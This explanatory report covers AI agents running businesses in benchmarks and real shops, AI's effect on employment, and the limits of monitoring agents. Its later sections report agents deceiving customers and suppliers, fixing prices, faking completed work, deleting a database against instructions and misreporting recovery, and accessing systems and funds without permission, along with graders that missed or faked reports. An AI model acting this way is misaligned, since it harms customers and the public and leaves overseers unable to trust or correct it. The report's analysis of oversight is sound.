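Andon Labs uses a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 to compare AI models. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee, and it goes bankrupt after missing the fee for ten days. Some suppliers cheat, and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

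The first three results below come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The last comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which called it a record in August. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Money at the end of the year | Share of the human estimate |
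|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | 18% |

All four agents made money, which Claudius failed to do in its first month. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a human player's result, so an ordinary shopkeeper might well earn less.

Progress has been uneven. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the earlier Opus 4.6 at running the benchmark's vending business. A model can get worse at this task even if it improves at most others.

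### A real shop and a real café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them, so their pay does not depend on Luna's decisions.

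By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its sales far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter. The clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking for its removal. Carson still called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off.

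Many new shops lose money under human managers too, and some of the missing $40,000 probably went on one-off costs such as decoration and the first stock. Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison. But the problem with the soda had little to do with Luna's skill, because the business had put an agent into a step that a person could already do faster.

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026). Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. Distill Intelligence puts the café's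 sales, before costs, at 44,000 kronor, a little under $5,000.

### Real freelance projects

A company also has to produce something that customers will pay for. The Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can do this, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork. They include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

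An agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The index reports that 46% of failures involved poor quality and 36% involved unfinished work, such as a video that stopped early. Some failures had several causes. The early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and finding data.

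The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about one project in six, by July 2026. That is more than six times the first result, from less than a year earlier. The testers had also improved the setup, with better software around the model and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

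The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project. If every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would use the agent mainly for the kinds of project it does well. But the client would also have to spend time checking which results were acceptable.

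### A simulated office and two start-up experiments

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents on office work in a simulated software firm with its own code repository, shared files and chat program. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks range from programming to personnel and finance. The best agent at first completed 24% of them, and a later version of the paper reported 30% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the results are mainly useful as a record of how agents fail.

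In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar with a real start-up, HurumoAI, which he staffed almost entirely with AI agents. He described it in the podcast *Shell Game* and in WIRED magazine. The agents reported user tests and development work that had never happened. They did little until he prompted them, and then they could be hard to stop. After he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought for running them. With substantial human help, the company did release a working product, an app that procrastinates online on the user's behalf.

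In Eggers's experiment with business students at New York University, by contrast, the students stayed in charge of the start-ups. This kept the agents from sitting idle, but the students had to accept much of the work without checking it, so they could have missed made-up results like those Ratliff found.

### Why long processes go wrong

Even small error rates add up over a long process. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

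Checking helps a lot. Suppose a second program catches 90% of the mistakes, and the agent then gets one more try with the same 99% chance of success. A step now goes wrong in two ways:

- The agent makes a mistake and the checker misses it: 1% × 10% = 0.1%.
- The checker catches the mistake but the second try also fails: 1% × 90% × 1% = 0.009%.

The chance of a lasting mistake falls from 1% to about 0.11% per step, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

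In practice, mistakes often have the same causes. An agent that has misread the returns policy will probably misread it again on the second try, and a checker based on the same model may make the same error. If half of the mistakes are of a kind that the checker never notices, it catches only 45% of all mistakes, and the chance of completing all 100 steps falls to about 57%.

The Remote Labor Index provides good evidence of this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software, which current agents also find difficult. The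 critic agent in the same tests did improve the work, so a critic can be useful without being reliable enough to give final approval.

This arithmetic can also be too pessimistic. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. An agent that got 99.9% of messages right would get through 3,000 without a mistake only 5% of the time. Yet the best agents finish the year with a profit, because most mistakes in a shop do little lasting damage. If a drink is too expensive on Monday, the agent can lower the price on Tuesday. The calculation applies better to work that a single mistake, such as a large payment to the wrong account, can ruin.

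Longer projects were not harder for agents in the Remote Labor Index either. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they finished some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. For a company deciding what to hand over to agents, the kind of work may matter more than the number of steps.

### Which failures have become rarer

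Of the obstacles to AI agents running a business on their own, lack of skill has shrunk the most. Claudius went from guessing prices to finding suppliers and selling at a profit in about nine months. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores also suggests that agents are becoming more skilled.

Agents have also become somewhat harder to talk into bad deals, but less so when people try seriously. Customers in Project Vend's second phase, who were polite, got far fewer discounts than those in the first, but the newspaper's reporters still emptied the business. A shop open to the public is likely to have a few customers like the reporters. Opus 4.8 did poorly in the vending simulation partly because it had trouble with dishonest suppliers.

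In the real shop, the AI agent Luna still loses track of things over weeks. It wrote an attendance policy and then failed to apply it for months, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the strongest models by then, so a stronger model might have remembered the policy.

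Claudius gave away too much, but some later models lied or fixed prices to make more money, and such misconduct has not steadily declined with newer models. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. Opus 4.8 behaved much better, though it still joined some price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 then told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

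Opus 5, which holds the record, also invented competing offers and ignored complaints that warranted refunds. TechFeed reports that it broke 11 agreements with rivals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be true because Anthropic used its standard safety tests, while Andon Labs tested the model in a competitive market.

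Agents in the simulation are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, whereas a real owner would probably add some rules. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, but Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from real business. Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a good result, since Distill Intelligence reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without it.

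### How far the trials can be trusted

Advocates can fairly say that any list of failures goes out of date quickly. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by the same factor again, it would be close to 100%. It will probably rise more slowly, because the remaining projects are the ones agents find hardest, but a score of 40% or 50% within a year or two would not be surprising. Anthropic also points out that an agent does not have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, only competitive with people at a lower cost.

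But even a high score would leave much of a business's work untested. The index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and every project it includes begins with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions. Someone running a design studio also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their complaints when an advertisement fails.

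Legal risk is especially hard to test. In the office shop, a colleague happened to know about the onion law and spoke up in time. In the vending simulation, forming a price cartel only brings in more money, whereas a real company could be prosecuted for it. A score that rewards the cartel may therefore overstate the agent's value to its owner.

Short trials also miss rare events. If a business faces a serious fraud attempt once every two years on average, a five-month trial has about a 19% chance of including one. Repeating a simulation helps only with events its designers thought to include, and fraudsters keep inventing new methods.

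More evidence may come soon from Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that lets other people hand their businesses to agents with access to email, phones and bank accounts. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. If Andon Labs publishes the results of every business that joins, including those that close, readers could learn how often agents make a profit after paying for the AI and for the hours people spend rescuing the business. Results reported only by successful owners would be much weaker evidence.

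## Whether AI is helping workers or replacing them

An AI agent that cannot run a shop alone may still answer half of a company's customer questions, which can change how many people the company employs. Technology executives often describe such agents to the public as help for workers, and to investors as a way to lower costs or slow hiring. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has repeatedly done both.

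### What Benioff told different audiences

At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, Benioff rejected warnings about white-collar jobs. "Maybe they have AI I don't have," he said, according to ITPro's *‘Humans must remain at the center of the story’*. The trade site Salesforce Ben quotes him as expecting "a radical augmentation of the workforce" and no huge layoffs.

Later that month, Kahn (2025) asked Benioff in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment* whether Salesforce was moving its support staff to other jobs or shrinking. Benioff replied that he was "constantly moving people around" and gave no numbers. He said people had to check the AI because it was only about 90% accurate, even with Salesforce's data.

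The table sets these remarks beside what he said over the following months.

| Date | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summit audience | AI will augment the workforce |
| July 2025 | Readers of Fortune | "The humans are not going away" |
| August 2025 | Podcast listeners | Support staff cut from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads" |
| September 2025 | Investment analysts | Salesforce can "reduce everybody's support cost" |
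| April 2026 | The public, on X | Salesforce is hiring 1,000 graduates and interns |
| May 2026 | Investors | No more engineers or administrators, and growth mostly in sales |

The last two statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory. Salesforce has had about 15,000 engineers for two years, according to *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (Burleigh, 2026). If a tenth of them leave each year, the company can hire 1,500 people without increasing the total. Salesforce had also cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in February, including some on the team for Agentforce, its agent product, according to *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs* (Angelo, 2026). In his post, Benioff named Agentforce as something the new graduates would work on.

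### The cut in Salesforce's support staff

The August podcast caused an outcry because Benioff had spent the summer saying that AI would not do this. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service jobs* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes his explanation that AI agents now handled half of customer conversations and people handled the other half. Half of 9,000 is 4,500, so the new headcount is about what one would expect if the number of conversations had not changed.

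A spokesperson told Burleigh that Salesforce no longer needed to fill support jobs when people left, and had moved "hundreds" of employees to other work. In February 2026, a spokesperson denied both that Salesforce had laid off 4,000 employees and that it had replaced 4,000 roles with AI (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). The company attributed the decline to transfers, unfilled posts and ordinary departures over several months.

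The denial of layoffs may be accurate, but the denial that AI replaced workers is hard to accept. Even if Salesforce moved as many as 900 people, another 3,100 support jobs disappeared, about a third of the original team. AI agents took over work those people used to do, and Salesforce chose not to refill their jobs, which is replacement even without layoffs. The process took months, so much of it was probably under way when Benioff gave his assurances in July.

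Under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", Salesforce acknowledges that its support team shrank but also describes some good outcomes for employees. A manager who needed to double the team that evaluates the agents' answers recruited support engineers who already knew the products. Ma (2025) reported in *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce* that 51% of hiring across the company in the first quarter of 2025 was internal.

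The size of the saving is less clear. In July 2025 Benioff said support costs had fallen 17%, but the cut he announced a month later was 44% of the support staff. Timing may explain part of the difference, but Salesforce also has to pay for the agents and the people who evaluate them. Kahn reported that the agents resolved 85% of customer enquiries, while Salesforce later put the figure at 63%. The two figures may count different things, so a customer considering Agentforce should ask which one applies.

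### "Digital labor" and human agency

Other executives are more consistent than Benioff, though they also have products to sell. Nvidia's Jensen Huang hopes that in ten years the company will have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents, or 100 each. Angelo presents this as a promise that agents will boost productivity without cutting headcount. But Huang also wants the workforce to be "as small as possible, as big as necessary", which would allow Nvidia to hire far fewer people than its growth would once have required.

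Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been the most willing to predict replacement. In May 2025 he told developers to expect a billion-dollar company with one employee, and by July he was warning of large losses of white-collar work. Angelo cites his view that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within a few years. The predictions of a one-person company and of job losses describe much the same change, which founders may see as an opportunity and graduates as a danger.

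Salesforce calls what its agents provide "digital labor". Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) reports a senior official's assurance that the company wants to augment people. But companies usually compare the price of software with that of other software, and calling it labour invites them to compare it with wages instead. This lets the vendor charge more, but it also leads buyers to ask whose wages they would save.

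Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* argues that as AI agents do more of the work, people gain more room to direct it and make decisions. In its survey, 66% of AI users said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier.

Those benefits are real for the people who report them, but Microsoft surveyed only people who had work and used AI in it, so it missed anyone whose job had disappeared. The answers also concern control over tasks. A support worker may have much more freedom in handling a difficult complaint but no influence over whether the company fills the next vacancy. Microsoft accepts that some jobs "will go away".

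### How both messages can be true

Suppose a support team of ten people answers 1,000 questions a week, 100 each. AI then starts drafting the replies, so each person can answer 200. The number of people the company needs is the number of questions divided by the number each person can answer.

| Situation | Questions a week | Answers per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
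| With AI, demand flat | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| With AI, demand doubled | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |

AI automates the same task in both of the last two rows. If demand stays flat, the company needs only half the team. It could dismiss five people at once or leave posts empty as people leave. If it does the latter, everyone who stays could truthfully say that AI helped them, but job seekers would find fewer openings.

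If demand doubles, all ten jobs survive and the company keeps replacing people who leave. Meeting that demand without AI would have taken 20 people, but demand might not have doubled without AI, because customers may have come for the faster or cheaper service. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this effect the Jevons paradox and gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew in branches with cash machines while their work changed.

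A company can also respond by improving the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that a bank whose junior analysts work faster could employ fewer of them, or keep them all and ask for deeper analysis.

At Salesforce, AI seems to be replacing support workers and helping salespeople. People contact support when something goes wrong, so cheaper answers do not lead to many more calls. In sales, Benioff says the company had failed to follow up on more than 100 million potential customers because it lacked staff, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. Agents can now contact them, which creates more deals for salespeople to close. Storyboard18's *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support roles for AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Salesforce planned to hire 5,000 sales staff.

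### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a time, at the same group of firms, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

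They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

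About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, and the decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the support team that shrinks without layoffs. The figure therefore does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI causes the employment gap for young workers. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

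Timing is another difficulty, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before the chatbot's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that some trends had diverged earlier, particularly around the pandemic. They reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by the time of the release, so the later decline is more than a return to normal.

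### Studies that find little effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites similar results by Chandar, who compared more and less exposed occupations in a large US household survey. Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study. These findings are compatible with the payroll study's because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and household surveys include too few of them for precise estimates.

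Other research supports the idea that the change occurs in hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower junior hiring. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a British study with a similar result.

Employers' hiring plans are more encouraging. Angelo cites an American survey in which employers expected to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026. Only 11.4% planned to hire fewer, and just under 16% of those gave AI as a reason, or less than 2% of all employers surveyed. Plans are weaker evidence than payroll records, and an employer that no longer needs a trainee because its team uses AI may blame lower demand for not hiring one.

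Payroll data also exclude freelancers, whom clients can stop using without announcing it. A study in the *International AI Safety Report* found that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

The strongest evidence that AI helps workers also concerns beginners. In a large study of customer support cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, an AI assistant raised productivity much more for novices than for experienced workers, probably by passing on what the best workers do. AI can therefore be most useful to the people employers are hiring less often. A manager may conclude that trainees are now better value for their pay, or that the team needs fewer of them.

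### What AI companies' usage data add

Anthropic classifies uses of its Claude models as automation, when the user hands over a task, or augmentation, when the user works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these data to occupations and found that young people's employment fell mainly where automation was common. In occupations where people mostly worked with the AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

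This is the best reason to suspect AI, since interest rates would not obviously harm one group and spare the other. But the data cover conversations with Claude, not what happens to the job afterwards. An accountant who hands Claude a whole spreadsheet may spend the time saved advising clients, while one who works with Claude on a report may become so productive that the firm never hires an assistant. The main results also rely on usage data published in March 2025, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked them against releases up to April 2026.

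Microsoft's data are even less suited to answering this question. The company analysed about 105,000 Copilot conversations from one week in February 2026 and found that 49% supported mental work such as analysis and problem-solving. Microsoft presents this as AI expanding what people can do, but the same conversations could equally mean that AI was doing an analyst's work.

### What the layoff counts measure

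Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026. That was 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, when the share was about 5%.

The share of job cuts blamed on AI rose partly because other cuts fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced cuts in total through November, down 41% from a year earlier. Without the cuts blamed on AI, the total would have fallen by about half. American employers added 178,000 jobs in March, more than all the cuts they attributed to AI in eleven months.

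The number of job cuts attributed to AI can change sharply from month to month. Employers blamed AI for about 1,300 cuts in October and 20,992 in November, or 28% of all cuts announced that month. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. It is based in Ohio, where announced cuts jumped from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790, so this one plan may explain much of the increase. If so, most of those jobs would still exist today, because the plan runs until 2030.

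Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, thinks the more important change is that consumer goods makers and insurers, not only technology companies, now cite AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That suggests the use of AI, or at least its use as an explanation, is spreading.

### Whether companies give AI too much credit or too little

Executives have a reason to exaggerate how much work AI has replaced. Investors may reward a company for cutting jobs because of its technology but punish it for cutting them because of weak sales. A company that sells AI agents also advertises its product when it says they replaced workers. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that, after Benioff's podcast, a former Salesforce employee called his account a lie and said the company's AI was "not ready for primetime".

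Forrester argues that technology companies, including Block and Oracle, lay people off to free up money for AI infrastructure, and the public then hears that AI replaced them. Forrester counts a layoff as true replacement only if AI is doing the laid-off workers' jobs the next day, which it considers rare.

The argument fits Oracle well. Angelo also reports that Oracle and Meta cut staff to offset the cost of AI investment, not because AI had made them more efficient. The argument fits Block less well, since Jack Dorsey justified the cuts there by what a smaller company could do with AI. If AI's capabilities were not the reason, a restructuring that began in 2024 is a more likely explanation than the cost of data centres. Forrester's test is also a little too strict. If AI does 60% of a dismissed employee's work, colleagues absorb 20% and the company drops the rest, AI has still replaced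 most of the job.

According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast propose a more practical standard: an employer who blames AI should name the work it changes. Benioff's explanation meets this standard because he identified customer conversations and the share of them that agents handle, while an announcement that only mentions "AI efficiency" does not.

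Executives can also have reasons to understate how much AI is replacing workers, since talk of replacement frightens employees and customers and may attract politicians' attention. Salesforce's later denial is an example. Amazon's Andy Jassy attributed the October 2025 cuts to culture, only months after predicting that AI would shrink the office workforce. Neither the denial nor the prediction establishes how many of the jobs AI took over.

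Companies that never announce a cut are even harder to judge. Mitchell reports that critics held up Salesforce's rival ServiceNow as the better example because it kept its headcount steady while AI agents handled 75% of support queries. But according to Salesforce Ben, ServiceNow expected AI to save it $100 million in headcount costs that year. If those savings came from hiring fewer people than it otherwise would have, they would not appear in layoff counts.

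Such omissions may distort the layoff counts more than cuts wrongly blamed on AI do, because young people's employment seems to be falling mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them.

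## How the visions treat oversight and the failure of agents

A company that hires fewer people because agents do the work also has fewer people to notice the agents' mistakes. Vendors and consultancies acknowledge this and promise oversight. They mostly mean software that monitors other software, with a few people above the loop to handle what it reports.

### Registers, access limits and logs

A company cannot supervise agents it doesn't know about. SAP cites a survey by its LeanIX business in which 98% of companies had deployed agents or planned to, but fewer than half could see a list of them. It also repeats a Gartner estimate that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Only 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for their agents.

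SAP offers its AI Agent Hub as a remedy. The hub finds agents from SAP, Microsoft, Google and several other vendors and lists them in a register. If a purchasing department built an agent to match invoices to orders, someone would rate its risk and approve it, and the hub would then limit which systems it could reach. According to SAP, agents in live use can call only verified connections to other software, and they lose access if a connection's verification changes. The hub would also log each step, so an employee could trace a wrong payment back to the search that caused it.

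Another function, agent mining, compares what an agent did with the path its designers planned. This would catch an agent that skipped the purchase order, but it would probably not have caught the $45,000 invoice, because that agent followed its written procedure, which was out of date.

Some of these controls may not be ready. SAP promised to release the hub by the end of September 2026, but an undated notice from SAP LeanIX lists session logs and central access control as planned features. Forrester also wants proof that the hub can control other vendors' agents as tightly as SAP's own. If it can't, a company could have a complete list of its agents and still be unable to stop some of them.

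### McKinsey's plan for supervision

McKinsey describes people's role more fully. It wants governance to run continuously, because agents do, and would have other agents do much of the checking. Critic agents would challenge results, guardrail agents would enforce company policy, and compliance agents would track regulation. People above the loop would hold "final accountability" and adjust how much humans are involved in each process.

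McKinsey bases its figure of two to five people for 50 to 100 agents on its own experience with whole processes, such as taking on a new customer or closing the books. It doesn't say how many mistakes those people caught or missed. McKinsey sees the challenge as finding enough oversight to manage risk "without pulling agents back to human speed".

McKinsey concedes that the supply of human oversight will limit the use of agents. At its ratio of 10 to 50 agents per person, a company with Gartner's 150,000 agents would need 3,000 to 15,000 supervisors. That requirement is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's advice to move as quickly as possible. A company that tries to keep to the ratio and move quickly will be tempted to give each supervisor more agents.

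### Seven seconds per action

Suppose each agent takes 200 actions a day, such as looking up a supplier, changing a record or sending an email. This is not an extreme assumption, since it means 20 to 40 runs a day at Redress Compliance's estimate of five to ten actions per run. The table shows the time available for each action if the supervisors work eight hours without a break and do nothing else.

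| Supervisors | Agents | Actions a day | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10,000 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 20,000 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.9 |

Seven seconds is enough to read a line of a log, but not to open an invoice and find the order it belongs to.

Many actions need no review. If only one in ten changes anything outside the agent's own notes, the team of five has 72 seconds to review each of those. That might be enough for an invoice that matches its order exactly, but not for a disputed one. The same five people also have to handle the exceptions and keep the policies up to date.

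### What sampling, alarms and fixed limits can recover

The team could check a random sample instead. If a proper check takes two minutes, five people can check 1,200 of the 20,000 actions, or 6%, in a full day's work. This works well for frequent mistakes. If the agents get 1% of actions wrong, the day's sample will contain about 12 of the 200 errors, and somebody should soon see the pattern. But a mistake that happens once a day would take about 17 days on average to turn up, and a single disastrous payment would have a 94% chance of never being checked.

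Companies can improve these odds by always checking the largest payments. But sampling still catches mistakes only after they have happened, and only if the reviewer recognises them.

Exception reports free much more of the supervisors' time. Suppose 20 of the day's 20,000 actions are harmful, and an alarm catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The team then gets 18 real alerts and about 200 false ones, with 11 minutes for each instead of seven seconds. But only one alert in 12 is real, so reviewers may start dismissing them habitually, and the alarm misses two harmful actions entirely.

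Oversight also requires someone to act on alerts. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged one run of OpenAI's agents on 27 June 2026, but the run continued until a service failed a week later.

Fixed limits work without anyone paying attention. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $10,000 applies that limit to all 20,000 actions, at any hour, before the money leaves. This is the best kind of check for risks a company can specify in advance, but it won't catch a payment within the limit that goes to the wrong supplier.

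### Why checking agents may miss the same mistakes

McKinsey's critic agents could judge cases that fixed limits don't cover. But a critic built on the same language model as the worker may miss the same errors. Anthropic suspected this problem with its shopkeeping agent and the AI boss it appointed to supervise that agent.

Adding checkers helps less than it seems to. Suppose three checkers each catch 90% of mistakes. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of mistakes get past all three. But if 5% of mistakes are of a kind none of them can catch, about 5% get through, 50 times as many. A fourth checker of the same type would make almost no difference.

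*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. A second model, which was grading the research task, did not consistently flag this behaviour as a problem. On 6 October 2026, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

This is limited evidence for shared blind spots, since a model that grades research answers may never have been instructed to look for misconduct. It does show that a second model is not automatically a safeguard. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, worries that if a grader overlooks cheating during training, it will reward the model for it and make the model more likely to cheat again.

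A critic from a different developer should have somewhat different weaknesses. A bank statement may be an even better check, because it records where the money went regardless of what the agents concluded.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence on monitoring. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases if companies applied it. But METR collected the cases for a study of February and March 2026, mostly from tests and what developers chose to publish, and it cannot rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

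### What happened when agents failed

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without approval. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back, according to Fortune (2025).

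Lemkin lost time, and NDTV (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promising to refund him. Replit also began to separate the databases that agents use for development from the ones that customers' businesses depend on. This is a sensible fix that software companies had long used with human programmers.

The Australian case affected people who had never bought an agent. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

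Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. After a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 29 days later. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

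Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The public paid for the response, which included a taskforce and a rapid review.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this about three months later. Publication also depends on whether the company is willing to disclose a case. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it.

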